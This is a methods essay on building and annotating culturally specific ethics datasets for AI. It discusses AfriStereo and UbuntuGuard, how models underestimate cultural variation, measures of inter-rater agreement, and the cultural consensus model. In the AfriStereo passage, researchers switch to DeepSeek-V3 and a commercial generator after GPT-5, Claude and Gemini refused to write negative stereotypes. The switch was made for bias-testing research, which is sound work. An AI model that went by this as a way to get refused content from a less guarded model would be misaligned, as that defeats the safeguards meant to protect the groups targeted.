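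Muthugala and colleagues test whether models can apply widely shared values in Sri Lankan settings and in Sinhala, and many models struggle with Sinhala. Averaged over all the models, the instructions also mattered more for some values than others. For authority, accuracy was 61.5% under the Sri Lankan instructions and 53.7% under the universal ones. The test is useful for finding models that work badly in Sinhala, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that a model needs local training to give acceptable answers, except perhaps when the model must be small enough to run on a community's own computers.

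A more local test would concentrate on questions that insiders answer better than outsiders. The researcher could try her draft questions on people from another region and keep the ones they get wrong. She would then drop the rumour question but keep the one about the boy's mother's brother.

### Letting a model add to what people said

GPT-5-Mini wrote all the English records in LKValues. Other projects begin with people's own words and use models to produce more.

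Volunteers for AfriStereo supplied 1,163 stereotypes. Le Beux and colleagues wanted more detailed ones, but safeguards in GPT-5, Claude and Gemini stopped those models from writing negative content about groups. The team therefore used DeepSeek-V3 and then a commercial data generator, with the volunteers' stereotypes as examples. This added 3,917 items, for a total of 5,080.

The generated additions changed the mix of topics in the collection. Gender was the subject of 29% of the volunteers' stereotypes but only 9% of the generated ones, while ethnicity and profession together made up 32% of the volunteers' and 69% of the generated ones. The wording also differed. A volunteer might write "lawyers are liars", while the generated items include "Matatu drivers drive like maniacs" (a matatu is a Kenyan minibus). Treating all 5,080 stereotypes as community views would misrepresent what these volunteers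 had in mind.

Le Beux and colleagues say the new items remain culturally authentic, although they hadn't finished validating them. They sensibly stored the generated items separately and used only the volunteers' stereotypes to test 11 language models. Nine showed a statistically significant preference for the stereotypes over statements of the opposite.

In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) relied on models for a more important step. They wanted to test programs that check whether a chatbot's replies break a set of rules, and started with questions from the 155 African experts in Google's Amplify pilot, described earlier. GPT-5 used each question, its country and its subject to write five to eight rules for how a chatbot should respond. Two other models then wrote one conversation that obeyed the rules and one that broke them, and Google Translate put everything into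 African languages.

The experts wrote the questions, but GPT-5 generated the rules, which contain the ethical judgements. For example, a Nigerian expert identified a local problem by asking about young smokers' belief that their age protects them, but the rule for how a chatbot should respond came from GPT-5. The builder could have asked the experts to approve or correct a sample of the rules, which would have taken them much less time than writing the rules.

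The team lost many items to poor translation. Four native speakers, one each for Swahili, Igbo, Yoruba and Hausa, each read 20 translated items. The team used their judgements to set a passing mark for an automatic quality score, then applied that mark to all the languages. The Tumbuka translations scored close to zero, so the team dropped the language. In Igbo, only 98 of 388 test items passed. The score took a lot of computation, so the team calculated it only for the test set, and more than 15,000 translated training items have no quality score.

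These problems also affect the test's results. DeepSeek-3.1 scored 98.4 out of 100 when the rules and conversations were in English and 80.6 when both were in African languages. Some of the drop probably comes from the model's weakness in those languages, but some may come from translations that passed despite errors. Abdullahi and colleagues acknowledge that they depend heavily on synthetic text and describe the work as a proof of concept.

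In *Fine-Tuning as Repair?*, Dal Molin and Rowe gave people a larger role. They curated a dataset with 65 participants and used it to fine-tune LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Another 19 people then talked to the trained model and evaluated it for gender bias. Using separate evaluators was a good choice because people who helped make the data might be inclined to see an improvement. The project is a proof of concept about gender bias, so it doesn't establish that the method would work for a community's ethics. But it does show that participants can help make the training data as well as answer a survey beforehand.

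### Models make societies look alike

Letting a model expand the data is riskier if the model underestimates how much communities differ. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) found evidence of such underestimation in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. They used a survey of more than 25,000 people, mostly students, from 90 societies, who rated 150 everyday scenarios, such as laughing at a funeral. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict each society's average ratings.

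The models predicted differences between societies that were only 43% to 49% as large as those in the survey. They were also poor at predicting which societies would be stricter. The correlation with the survey averaged between 0.23 and 0.33, depending on the model. The models did much better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary acts such as talking or reading a newspaper. When the question named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to those they had predicted for the United States.

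Asking the models in the local language helped a little. It removed 22% to 69% of the shortfall in variation, depending on the model. But in a closer check on four societies, the extra variation brought only two of the four models' answers closer to the survey. In the other two models, it may have been noise.

Expanding a dataset with such a model could shrink or erase the differences that the interviews found. Suppose people rate from 1 to 5 how wrong it is for a man to refuse to pay for his father's brother's son. Hill averages 4.5 and River 2.5, a gap of 2 points. The model then writes three new records for each one the researcher collected, and the gap in the new records is only 1 point. The gap in the combined data is then (2 + 3 × 1)/4, or 1.25 points.

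The study is only indirect evidence about expansion. Eriksson and colleagues asked for national averages and didn't show the models any records from those societies, and such examples might keep a model closer to what people said. The survey also covered manners rather than duties to relatives, and newer models may do better. Still, none of the four models could tell Algeria from Saudi Arabia, and a model that can't do that seems unlikely to get the differences between Hill and River right.

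The researcher can still use a model for safer work, such as changing names, places and the wording of a user's question, as long as she forbids it to change the clan, the relationship or the land. She should mark every record it writes, hold back some of the villagers' answers, and check that the gap between the clans is as large in the generated records as in those answers. Ten versions of each of 60 interview records would give her 600 records, which a villager could read in 20 hours at two minutes each. Reading 150,000 would take 5,000 hours.

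## Measuring agreement between the people who judge

The three Sri Lankan annotators who labelled the same 100 news reports had a kappa of 0.81. Kappa is one of several measures of inter-rater agreement, or how much people agree when judging the same items, most of which correct for chance. A high score on one measure is not conclusive, because another can give the opposite impression of the same answers.

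Suppose a researcher writes 100 cases in which a man refuses to help a relative and asks two elders whether each refusal was wrong or acceptable. The elders give the same answer in 92 cases.

### The measures and their formulas

If two people each answer yes or no on 100 cases and give the same answer on 92, their percentage agreement is 92%. This measure is easy to understand, but it includes agreement by luck. Two people who tossed coins instead of reading the cases would agree on about 50 of them.

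Several measures correct for luck with the same formula:

(*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>)/(1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>).

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance. The measures differ mainly in how they estimate *p*<sub>e</sub>.

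Cohen's kappa is for two people who judge all the same cases. It takes account of how often each person uses each answer:

*p*<sub>e</sub> = Σ *p*<sub>1k</sub> × *p*<sub>2k</sub>,

where *p*<sub>1k</sub> is the share of cases to which the first person gives answer *k*, and *p*<sub>2k</sub> is the second person's share.

Fleiss' kappa is for three or more people per case, who needn't be the same people each time. It counts the pairs of people who agree. If *n* people judge a case and *n*<sub>k</sub> of them give answer *k*, the agreement on that case is

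Σ *n*<sub>k</sub>(*n*<sub>k</sub> − 1)/(*n*(*n* − 1)).

When four elders say "wrong" and one says "acceptable", six of the ten pairs of elders agree, so agreement on that case is 0.6. The average over all cases is *p*<sub>o</sub>. *p*<sub>e</sub> is Σ *p*<sub>k</sub>², where *p*<sub>k</sub> is the share of all answers that are *k*.

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 for data in which one answer is much more common than the others. With *q* possible answers, its chance agreement is

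*p*<sub>e</sub> = Σ *p*<sub>k</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>k</sub>)/(*q* − 1).

Gwet's reasoning is that people guess only on cases they find hard, and that lopsided answers are a sign that few cases were hard.

Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead of agreements:

α = 1 − *D*<sub>o</sub>/*D*<sub>e</sub>.

*D*<sub>o</sub> is the average disagreement between two answers to the same case, and *D*<sub>e</sub> is the average disagreement between any two answers in the whole dataset. For answers such as "wrong" and "acceptable", a disagreement counts as 1. For ratings on a numerical scale, the disagreement is the squared difference between them, so a 5 against a 1 counts 16 times as much as a 5 against a 4. Alpha can also be calculated when some people skipped some cases.

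The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, is for numerical ratings. It divides the variation in the ratings into three parts:

ICC = σ²<sub>cases</sub>/(σ²<sub>cases</sub> + σ²<sub>raters</sub> + σ²<sub>rest</sub>).

The intraclass correlation splits the variation in ratings into real differences between the cases, differences in how strict the raters are, and everything else. The version known as ICC(2,1) treats the raters as a sample from a larger pool and estimates how reliable a single rater would be.

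| Measure | Suitable for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Any data, as a plain figure beside the others | Includes agreement by luck |
| Cohen's kappa | Two people who judge all the same cases, with unordered answers | Drops sharply when one answer is rare |
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more people per case, the same number each time, with unordered answers | Drops sharply when one answer is rare |
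| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more people, with unordered answers of which one is rare | Can stay high when people can't tell the cases apart |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of people, with ordered answers or gaps in the data | Drops sharply when one answer is rare |
| ICC | Ratings on a numerical scale | Falls when all the cases are much alike |

By one common rule of thumb, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is excellent. Krippendorff advised against relying on data with an alpha below 0.67. These cut-offs are conventions, and they don't adjust for when most of the answers are the same.

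### When nearly every answer is the same

This table shows two ways the two elders could have agreed 92 times. In the first row, they call almost every refusal wrong. In the second, they call half of the refusals acceptable. In both rows, each elder is the stricter one in four of the eight disagreements.

| Both say "wrong" | Both say "acceptable" | They differ | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 |
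|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2 | 8 | 92% | 0.29 | 0.91 |
| 46 | 46 | 8 | 92% | 0.84 | 0.84 |

In the first row, each elder says "wrong" 94 times and "acceptable" 6 times. For kappa, chance agreement is 0.94² + 0.06², or 0.887, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.887)/(1 − 0.887), or 0.29. For AC1, chance agreement is 2 × 0.94 × 0.06, or 0.113, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.113)/(1 − 0.113), or 0.91. In the second row, chance agreement is 0.5 for both measures.

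The 0.29 reflects a real problem rather than a quirk of the formula. In ten cases, at least one elder called the refusal acceptable, but the elders agreed on only two of those. If the dataset is meant to teach a model when a man may refuse, those ten cases matter most, and the elders' answers to them are unreliable.

A high AC1 doesn't show that two elders were responding to the cases they judged. Suppose each elder ignored the content of 100 cases and called six of them, picked at random, "acceptable" and the rest "unacceptable". They would still agree on about 89 cases, which gives an AC1 of 0.87 and a kappa of about 0.

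The simplest solution is to report the agreement on each answer separately. Agreement on an answer is twice the number of cases where both elders gave it, divided by the total number of times either elder gave it. This is (2 × 2)/(6 + 6), or 33%, for "acceptable" and (2 × 90)/(94 + 94), or 96%, for "wrong". The separate figures show that the elders agree about the rule but not about the exceptions.

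Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022) had this problem with real data in *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*. Trained students labelled 16,123 Reddit comments for moral concerns such as care, loyalty and purity. Most comments expressed none of them, and a majority of annotators found purity in only 323, or 2%. Fleiss' kappa was mostly low, so the team also calculated a version that sets chance agreement at 50% for a yes-or-no label, which gave medium to high values.

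The adjusted figures need the same caution as AC1. If two annotators each marked a random 2% of comments, they would agree on 96% of the comments, and the adjusted kappa would be 0.92.

### Four causes of disagreement

None of these measures can show why people disagree. The cause matters because different causes need different remedies, and one kind of disagreement needs no remedy.

| Cause | Example | Typical pattern | Check |
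|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear item | The case mentions "a cousin" without saying on which side of the family | Many people split on the same few cases | Ask people what they would need to know, then rewrite the case |
| Careless answers | A tired villager says "wrong" to everything after the fortieth case | One person disagrees with everybody, without a pattern | Repeat some cases, and include a few with obvious answers |
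| Different readings | One elder takes "he couldn't pay" to mean that he didn't want to | People are consistent, but retell the case differently | Ask each person to retell the case, then settle the facts and ask again |
| Different values | Hill and River, the two clans, put the duty on different relatives | People agree on the facts and stand by different verdicts | Ask for reasons, and see whether they hold in similar cases |

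Suppose two elders disagree about a man who "couldn't pay". The researcher asks both to assume he had no money at all. If they then agree, they had read the case differently. If one still says he should have borrowed the money, they probably have different values.

People can also interpret the task differently, as Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) found in *The Moralization Corpus*. Their annotators decided whether short German texts "moralize", defined as using a moral value to support a demand. "We should all stop eating meat because it causes unnecessary suffering to animals" counts, but a neutral report about child poverty doesn't.

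Five people judged the same 150 passages using the same written instructions. The two student assistants, who had worked on the project for a few months, marked 23% to 24% of the passages as moralizing. The three experts, who had more than a year's experience, marked 38% on average and agreed with one another more than the students did. This difference alone limits kappa. If a student marks 24% of the passages and an expert marks 38%, their kappa can't exceed 0.68, even if the expert marks every passage the student does.

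Becker and colleagues attribute the difference to the project's definition of moralizing, which is broader than the everyday one. That is plausible, though two students and three experts are too few to separate experience from personal habit. It also means that the experts' agreement is partly agreement about the project's rules. This is fine for linguists studying a phenomenon they have defined. But if the researcher in the village wanted to know what people there mean by "disrespect", training her annotators until they all used her definition would be a mistake.

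The German project also investigated disagreements between a language model and people. Two assistants reviewed the passages that the model had marked as moralizing but most people hadn't, and sorted them into three groups: neutral uses of moral words, missing context and borderline cases. They didn't know which model had produced each answer, and their kappa was 0.72. Two villagers could sort the elders' disagreements in the same way.

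### Asking the same person twice

Asking people to judge some cases twice is the best way to separate careless or uncertain answers from settled differences. Suppose villagers change their own verdict on 15% of the repeated cases, while two villagers disagree on 40%. If they all held the same views and differed only through occasional slips, two villagers would disagree about as often as one villager disagrees with himself. The gap between 15% and 40% must therefore come from more lasting differences between villagers.

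With two possible answers and independent slips, the share of pairs whose settled views differ is

*d* = (*b* − *s*)/(1 − 2*s*),

where *b* is the disagreement between people and *s* is the disagreement of people with themselves. Here *d* is 0.25/0.70, or about 36%. If *b* had also been 15%, *d* would be zero, and the researcher would have no evidence that the villagers hold different values.

A researcher who shows people the same case twice still can't tell whether they disagree because they hold different values or because they understood the case differently. An elder who misreads a case may misread it the same way next month. The researcher also can't detect a careless person who always gives the same answer, and so still needs to ask people for their reasons.

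The Hong Kong experiment described earlier gives some evidence about how stable moral answers are. Average ratings stayed steady after neutral conversations, but individual increases and decreases could have cancelled out. The persuasive chatbot had a lasting effect, so a person who gives a different answer later may really have changed their mind.

The South Korean survey excluded respondents who contradicted themselves when questions were reworded. This removes careless respondents but also people who are torn, so the remaining answers will look more settled than public opinion is.

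Even expert annotators can change many labels on review. Three of them reviewed passages in the German test set that the project had labelled as neutral and reclassified 278 as moralizing. Some of these changes may reflect differences between annotators rather than individuals changing their minds, because the reviewers weren't necessarily the people who had first labelled those passages.

Two weeks after the first interview, the researcher could hide ten repeated cases among new ones. If 30 villagers answer them, she can compare 300 pairs of answers. If 15% of the answers changed, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points, or somewhat more because some people are less consistent than others. Ten cases are too few to conclude much about a single elder.

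Disagreement that follows a pattern is another sign that people aren't just being careless. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) used about 35,000 tweets that 23 trained annotators had labelled for moral concerns. Agreement between the annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was low to moderate. The researchers trained one model to predict a label from the tweet alone and others that were also given the annotator's identity. The average score, out of 100, rose from 62.6 to 72.8 when the model could learn how each annotator responded to the text. If the disagreements had been random slips, identifying the annotator wouldn't have improved the predictions.

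Ren and colleagues conclude that these differences reflect moral perspectives. Some of them probably do, but a simpler model that learned only how readily each annotator used each label reached 66.8, which accounts for about 40% of the improvement. That part could come from a habit such as leaving doubtful tweets unmarked.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Practitioners with similar training can also disagree a great deal. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) gave three certified psychiatrists 360 chatbot replies to messages written as if by people with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction. After a 90-minute practice session together, each psychiatrist scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and potential harm.

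The ICC was 0.269 when the team pooled all the factors, so only about 27% of the variation in scores came from differences between the replies. No single factor reached 0.30. The psychiatrists disagreed most on replies about hallucinations and suicide, and least on those about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

Agreement was lowest on "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", which covers how clear a reply is about the chatbot's limits. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. A colleague gave 170 replies a 4, and the first psychiatrist gave 163 of those a 2.

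In an interview afterwards, the strict psychiatrist explained that a reply earned a high score only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, which few replies did. Without this explanation, the scores might make the psychiatrist look careless. The colleague was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The third psychiatrist cared most about whether a reply would lead someone to seek help, and thought a cold but safe answer could fail.

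On this factor, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, which is worse than chance. A negative alpha can arise when people rank replies in opposite orders, but also when they use different parts of the scale. If one person always gives a 4 and another always gives a 2, alpha is close to −1, even though neither has ranked any reply above another. The ICC for the same factor was slightly positive, at 0.087, so the psychiatrists ranked the replies in weakly similar orders but used very different standards.

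Jafari and colleagues argue that the disagreement came from different clinical frameworks (coherent ways of practising psychiatry), and that more discussion would only pressure people to conform. The argument is convincing for boundaries, where the psychiatrists' stated rules match their scores, but the evidence is weaker elsewhere. The interviews took place after the ratings, so some explanations may be hindsight. Each psychiatrist also rated each reply only once, so it is impossible to tell how much of the disagreement came from individual psychiatrists rating inconsistently.

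The paper also describes the harm scales inconsistently. In the methods section, 5 is the best score, but in the results it is the most harmful. Jafari and colleagues take the strict psychiatrist's high harm scores as a sign of a consistent, demanding outlook. If 5 was the best score, that psychiatrist saw the least harm.

A clearer questionnaire would have removed some of the disagreement about boundaries. All three psychiatrists would probably have agreed on whether a reply mentions that it comes from an AI, because that is a question of fact. Whether it has to mention this is a question of values, and asking each psychiatrist once would have recorded the answer better than 360 scores.

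### What averaging can and can't repair

A common response to low agreement is to recruit more people and average their ratings. Averaging *m* raters leaves the differences between cases as they are and divides the rest of the variation by *m*. The reliability of the average is therefore

*R* = *m* × ICC/(1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC),

which statisticians call the Spearman-Brown formula. With three raters and an ICC of 0.269, it gives 0.525, which matches the figure that Jafari and colleagues report for the average of their three psychiatrists. With 11 raters, it gives 0.80. A builder could therefore reach a respectable reliability by hiring eight more psychiatrists. For boundaries, where the ICC was 0.087, she would need 42 in all.

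Averaging works well when people are all trying to estimate the same thing and their errors are random. If the researcher asks 11 villagers how many bags of maize a year's school fees cost, the average of their guesses will usually be closer to the true figure than a single guess.

The psychiatrists judged boundaries by different rules. If one gives a reply a 4 and another gives it a 2, the average is 3, which follows neither rule. Adding psychiatrists makes the average more stable, but its value still depends on who is in the pool. It settles at 3.5 if three-quarters of them would give a 4 and the rest a 2, and at 3 if they divide equally. Either average could be highly reliable, but a model trained on it would learn a standard that no psychiatrist had proposed.

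In the village, averaging the Hill and River clans' answers would similarly produce one stable verdict for both. The researcher should check for such groups before paying for more raters. How to handle the remaining disagreement is a separate decision.

### How many raters are enough?

The number of raters needed depends on what the researcher wants to find out. The second and third columns of this table give the chance that a majority of randomly chosen raters matches the population's majority, first on a closely divided question and then on a less divided one. The last column gives the reliability of an average when the ICC is 0.269.

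| Raters per case | Majority correct, population split 60–40 | Majority correct, population split 80–20 | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65% | 90% | 0.53 |
| 5 | 68% | 94% | 0.65 |
| 11 | 75% | 99% | 0.80 |
| 25 | 85% | over 99% | 0.90 |

Many AI datasets use three to five raters per item. That is enough to identify the majority view when most people agree, but barely better than guessing when opinion is closely divided. Estimating the size of the split to within 10 points takes about 100 raters per item.

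These figures assume that each case has its own raters. Usually the same people judge many cases, and a strict person is strict in all of them. Suppose the standard deviation of strictness among villagers is half a point. With five raters, these differences alone give the average rating a margin of error of about 0.44 points, whether the raters judge 50 cases or 5,000. With 20 raters, the margin falls to about 0.22.

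Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how much difference this makes. They simulated two models from real ratings of how safe or offensive texts were. One answered as the human raters did, and the other gave the same answers except for 30% that the team changed at random. They then calculated how many ratings a test would need to detect that the altered model was worse.

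They ran the calculation once with raters drawn separately for each item, as if nobody judged more than one item, and once with each rater's habits kept across items. With 5,000 ratings of chatbot conversations, keeping those habits raised the p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance, from 0.019 to 0.045. Tests that ignore raters' habits therefore make results look more certain than they are.

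On a measure that compares the spread of answers to each item, the best number of raters per item also rose, from 40 to 100 for the conversations and from 9 to 20 for a set of social media comments. These figures aren't general targets, because the researchers had a fixed number of ratings to divide among the items. With 1,000 ratings, 100 raters per conversation leaves only ten conversations. For the comments, one rater each was most efficient when the measure was how often a model matched the majority answer.

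Pandita and colleagues also summarise two other studies from 2026, which both found that extra raters per item were often more useful than extra items. One concluded that 1,000 ratings in total could capture the range of human answers, as long as each item had more than ten raters. For a village dataset, 50 cases with 20 raters each would be a sensible starting point. The researcher should label every answer with a code for its rater, because otherwise nobody can account for raters' habits later.

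### How often datasets report agreement

Many datasets don't report how much their annotators agreed. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) examines data for detecting or testing harmful content in Hausa, Swahili and French. It counts each language within a dataset as a separate case, and only six of the 25 cases had a published agreement figure for that language's own labels.

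They didn't count agreement averaged over several languages, because the average can hide poor agreement in one of them. They also didn't count agreement between people and a model, or a check by a single person.

The six figures range from 0.13 to 0.75, but they are hard to compare. The two Hausa figures, 0.75 and 0.66, come from measures that set chance agreement regardless of how often people used each answer. When most answers are the same, such measures can give much higher results than ordinary kappa, as with the two elders' 92 agreements.

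The lowest figure, 0.13, comes from a Kenyan dataset with careful methods. Local fact-checkers judged whether passages were derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous. Onuoha and colleagues attribute the low agreement to a fault in the categories, which the dataset's creators designed for comparing countries. That may be right, since agreement was higher where a language community had designed its own categories. But the fact-checkers may also have had different views about what is dangerous, and a coefficient isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct. In another Swahili dataset, kappa rose from 0.435 to 0.552 over successive rounds. This suggests that some of the disagreement was fixable, although annotators can also converge by learning what the project expects.

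Projects that label abusive material can have a good reason not to measure agreement. Every extra rater has to read the same material, and that burden is hardest to spread in languages with the fewest annotators. This reason rarely applies to collecting ethical values, because cases about family duties are less distressing.

### Agreement among the wrong people

Raters can agree perfectly without representing anyone but themselves. For example, the three Hill elders from the referral chain have a percentage agreement of 100%, but this provides no information about River.

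Making the group more representative can lower its agreement score. Suppose any two people from the same clan agree on 95% of cases, and a Hill person and a River person agree on 55%. Four Hill raters would have an average agreement of 95%. With two raters from each clan, two of the six pairs are within a clan and four are between clans, so the average is (2 × 95 + 4 × 55)/6, or about 68%. A builder who has promised her funder 90% agreement therefore has a reason to leave out River raters.

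Projects sometimes deliberately select raters who tend to agree with others. Trager and colleagues began with 27 undergraduates and kept five for most of the work, partly because their labels were the most consistent with other people's. The team acknowledged that pushing for agreement can suppress real differences, and encouraged annotators not to ignore their own beliefs. The annotators leaned liberal and came from families with above-average incomes, and the team warned that the corpus doesn't represent the world's moral concerns.

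Agreement among elders is useful evidence for a claim about a tradition if they learned the custom separately. A claim about opinion requires a good sample, and disagreement within that sample is part of the result. If 60% of the village thinks the man must pay and 40% doesn't, two villagers chosen at random will agree only 52% of the time, so a dataset with much higher agreement on that question is probably missing some people's views.

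She can publish separate figures for agreement within Hill, within River and between the two clans. High agreement within each clan but low agreement between them would be good evidence that the clans have different rules. If agreement were low everywhere, she would go back and check the cases.

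## Combining judgements when people disagree

The researcher asks ten elders and ten younger adults about a man who pays his own child's school fees first and sends his uncle half of what the uncle asked for. Nine of the elders call this wrong and one calls it acceptable. Eight of the younger adults call it acceptable and two call it wrong. If she pools the answers, "wrong" wins by 11 to 9, and a dataset with one label per case will make it look as if the village narrowly disapproves, even though neither group is closely divided.

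The pooled result also depends on how many people she interviewed from each group. If she added five younger adults who split the same way as the younger adults she had already interviewed, "acceptable" would win by 13 to 12. If the village has 20 elders and 200 younger adults, and each group answers in the same proportions as her interviewees, only 26% of these villagers think the man is wrong.

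She can combine the answers in several ways, and each serves a different claim.

| Method | Result in this case | Claim it can serve | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | "Wrong", by 11 to 9 | That most of a population holds a view, if the sample fits the population | The size of the split, and who is on each side |
| Weighting by knowledge | Probably "wrong", if elders know the custom better | What a tradition holds | Rules that only a minority follows or knows |
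| Approval across groups | No answer | Which principles to put to the community for authorisation | Anything that one group rejects |
| Separate labels per group | Elders "wrong", younger adults "acceptable" | What each group thinks, or what each of several traditions holds | Differences within each group |
| Keeping every answer | Twenty answers, each with a code for the person | How opinion is distributed | Some privacy, and a simple instruction for the model |

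AI datasets usually use the majority label, and LKValues, the Sri Lankan project, applied a version of it when it set out to keep values that more than half of respondents endorsed. A researcher can still calculate the other four results later if she keeps every answer, but not if she keeps only the majority label.

### Weighting people by what they know

Suppose she wants to know what the village's custom says about the man, whether or not people like the custom. Some villagers know it better than others, so she wants to give their answers more weight. But she can't grade anyone's answers, because she doesn't know the right ones herself.

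In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) offered anthropologists a solution called the cultural consensus model. It works like marking an exam after losing the answer key. Students who know the subject mostly give the same answers as each other, while students who guess match others only by luck. The examiner can therefore use the pattern of matches to work out who knows the subject, and use those students' answers to reconstruct the key.

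The model assumes that each question has one correct answer for everyone in the sample, and that people answer independently, so that they agree only because they know the answer or guess alike. It also assumes that all the questions are equally hard, so that a single number, *D*, can describe each person's competence, which is the probability that they know the answer to a question. Romney and colleagues found in simulations that uneven difficulty did little harm to the results. Violating either of the first two assumptions can do serious harm.

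A person who doesn't know the answer picks one of the *L* options at random, so the probability of a correct answer is

*D* + (1 − *D*)/*L*.

On yes-or-no questions, someone with a competence of 0.7 will be right 85% of the time.

Two people always match when both know the answer. If at least one of them is guessing, they match with probability 1/*L*. Their overall match rate is therefore

*M*<sub>12</sub> = *D*<sub>1</sub>*D*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *D*<sub>1</sub>*D*<sub>2</sub>)/*L*.

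For yes-or-no questions, this rearranges to

*D*<sub>1</sub>*D*<sub>2</sub> = 2*M*<sub>12</sub> − 1.

This is the correction for guessing. Two people who match half the time, as coin tossers would, get a product of zero.

Suppose the mediator, an elder who settles land disputes and the treasurer of the burial society answer 200 yes-or-no questions about the village's custom.

| Pair | Match rate | Product of their competences |
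|---|---|---|
| Mediator and elder | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Mediator and treasurer | 0.815 | 0.63 |
| Elder and treasurer | 0.78 | 0.56 |

The researcher can now find the mediator's competence by multiplying the two products that include him, dividing by the third and taking the square root:

√(0.72 × 0.63/0.56) = 0.9.

The elder's competence is then 0.72/0.9, or 0.8, and the treasurer's is 0.63/0.9, or 0.7. With more people, there are more pairs than unknowns, so a statistical program finds the competences that best fit all the match rates.

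On one question, the mediator says yes and the other two say no. With these competences, the three are right 95%, 90% and 85% of the time. If the correct answer is yes, the probability of this pattern is 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.15, or 0.014. If the correct answer is no, it is 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.85, or 0.038. Assuming that yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the probability of yes is

0.01425/(0.01425 + 0.03825) ≈ 0.27.

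The model therefore records "no", with only moderate confidence. The mediator's answer outweighs either of the others alone but not both together. His competence would have to be above 0.96 for his answer to outweigh both.

The researcher has to ask people what the custom is. If younger adults are asked whether the man did wrong, many will give their own opinion, and the model will score their disagreement as ignorance of the custom. Romney and colleagues say that the model is for shared beliefs and that preferences need a different one.

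People who say yes out of politeness also distort the results. Two elders who say yes to everything will give the same answer every time and look perfectly competent. If half the correct answers are "no", a third elder who knows all of them will match each of the other two only half the time, so his corrected match with each will be zero. Balancing the questions between "yes" and "no" answers makes this pattern visible but doesn't remove it. Romney and his co-authors suggest repeating the analysis with a measure of covariance, which isn't sensitive to this kind of bias.

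### How well it works, and how many people it needs

Romney and colleagues first tested the model on questions whose answers they knew. They asked 41 students 40 true-or-false questions on general knowledge, such as whether Budapest is the capital of Hungary. They estimated each student's competence only from how often the students' answers matched, and these estimates correlated at 0.93 with the students' real scores. The model also recovered the right answer to 39 of the questions.

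They then tried it with four of the students, two who knew a lot and two who didn't. The model got 37 answers right. A simple majority would have settled 30 questions, all correctly, and left ten ties. Tossing a coin for the ties would have brought the total to about 35 right answers, so weighting added about two in this small test.

Their paper includes a table of the smallest number of informants needed. These figures are for settling at least 95% of yes-or-no questions.

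| Confidence required in each answer | Average competence 0.5 | Average competence 0.6 | Average competence 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 17 | 11 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 23 | 14 | 9 |
| 0.999 | 29 | 17 | 10 |

Nine elders with an average competence of 0.7 are enough for 99% confidence in nearly every answer. A village with only 20 elders could therefore have enough, but this depends on the model's assumptions, including that the elders answer independently. Romney and colleagues call the table a rough guide, and it treats the average competence as known. With 40 questions, a match rate of 0.86 has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and correcting for guessing doubles it.

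### Testing for a single shared culture

If everyone draws on the same set of correct answers, a single level of competence for each person should explain all the match rates, apart from chance variation. The researcher can check this with factor analysis, which finds the fewest underlying patterns, or factors, that could produce the match rates. The first factor should be several times as large as the second, and everyone's score on it should be positive. In the students' test, the first factor was about five times as large as the second.

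The model can fail this test, which is one of its strengths. Weller asked people in a Guatemalan town to classify 27 diseases as contagious or not, and as needing hot or cold remedies. On contagion, the first factor explained 69% of the variation and the second 8%, and average competence was 0.82. On remedies, the two factors explained 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 people had negative competence scores. Many writers had treated hot and cold remedies as a shared belief in Latin America, but Romney and colleagues concluded that these people had no coherent set of beliefs about them. They also looked for a shared set of beliefs among the 12 people with positive scores and didn't find one.

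Passing the test once is weaker evidence of shared beliefs than it seems. In *Against Idealism/Contra Consensus*, Aunger (1999) analysed interviews about forbidden foods with 450 people in the Ituri Forest, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The beliefs identified as shared changed each time he repeated the analysis on a different part of the data, for example after removing the youngest people or some of the questions. Random samples of different sizes from one ethnic group differed almost as much as samples from different ethnic groups. He could also fairly easily construct a sample that failed the test, although his other analyses suggested that the beliefs were shared.

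A researcher would not necessarily get such a sample by accident just because a determined critic can construct one. The variation between random samples is harder to dismiss. The researcher can look for it in her own data by splitting the elders into random halves several times and comparing the inferred answers. Any answer that changes from one half to the next should be recorded in the dataset as disputed. Lacy and Snodgrass (2016), in *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)*, also propose measuring how much a model improves on a simpler guess, instead of comparing the sizes of factors.

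### Does competence only measure conformity?

Aunger also makes a more basic objection. In the consensus model, competence is how much a person agrees with other informants, so "true knowledge" becomes whatever most informants believe. An elder who knows more than everyone else might then look incompetent.

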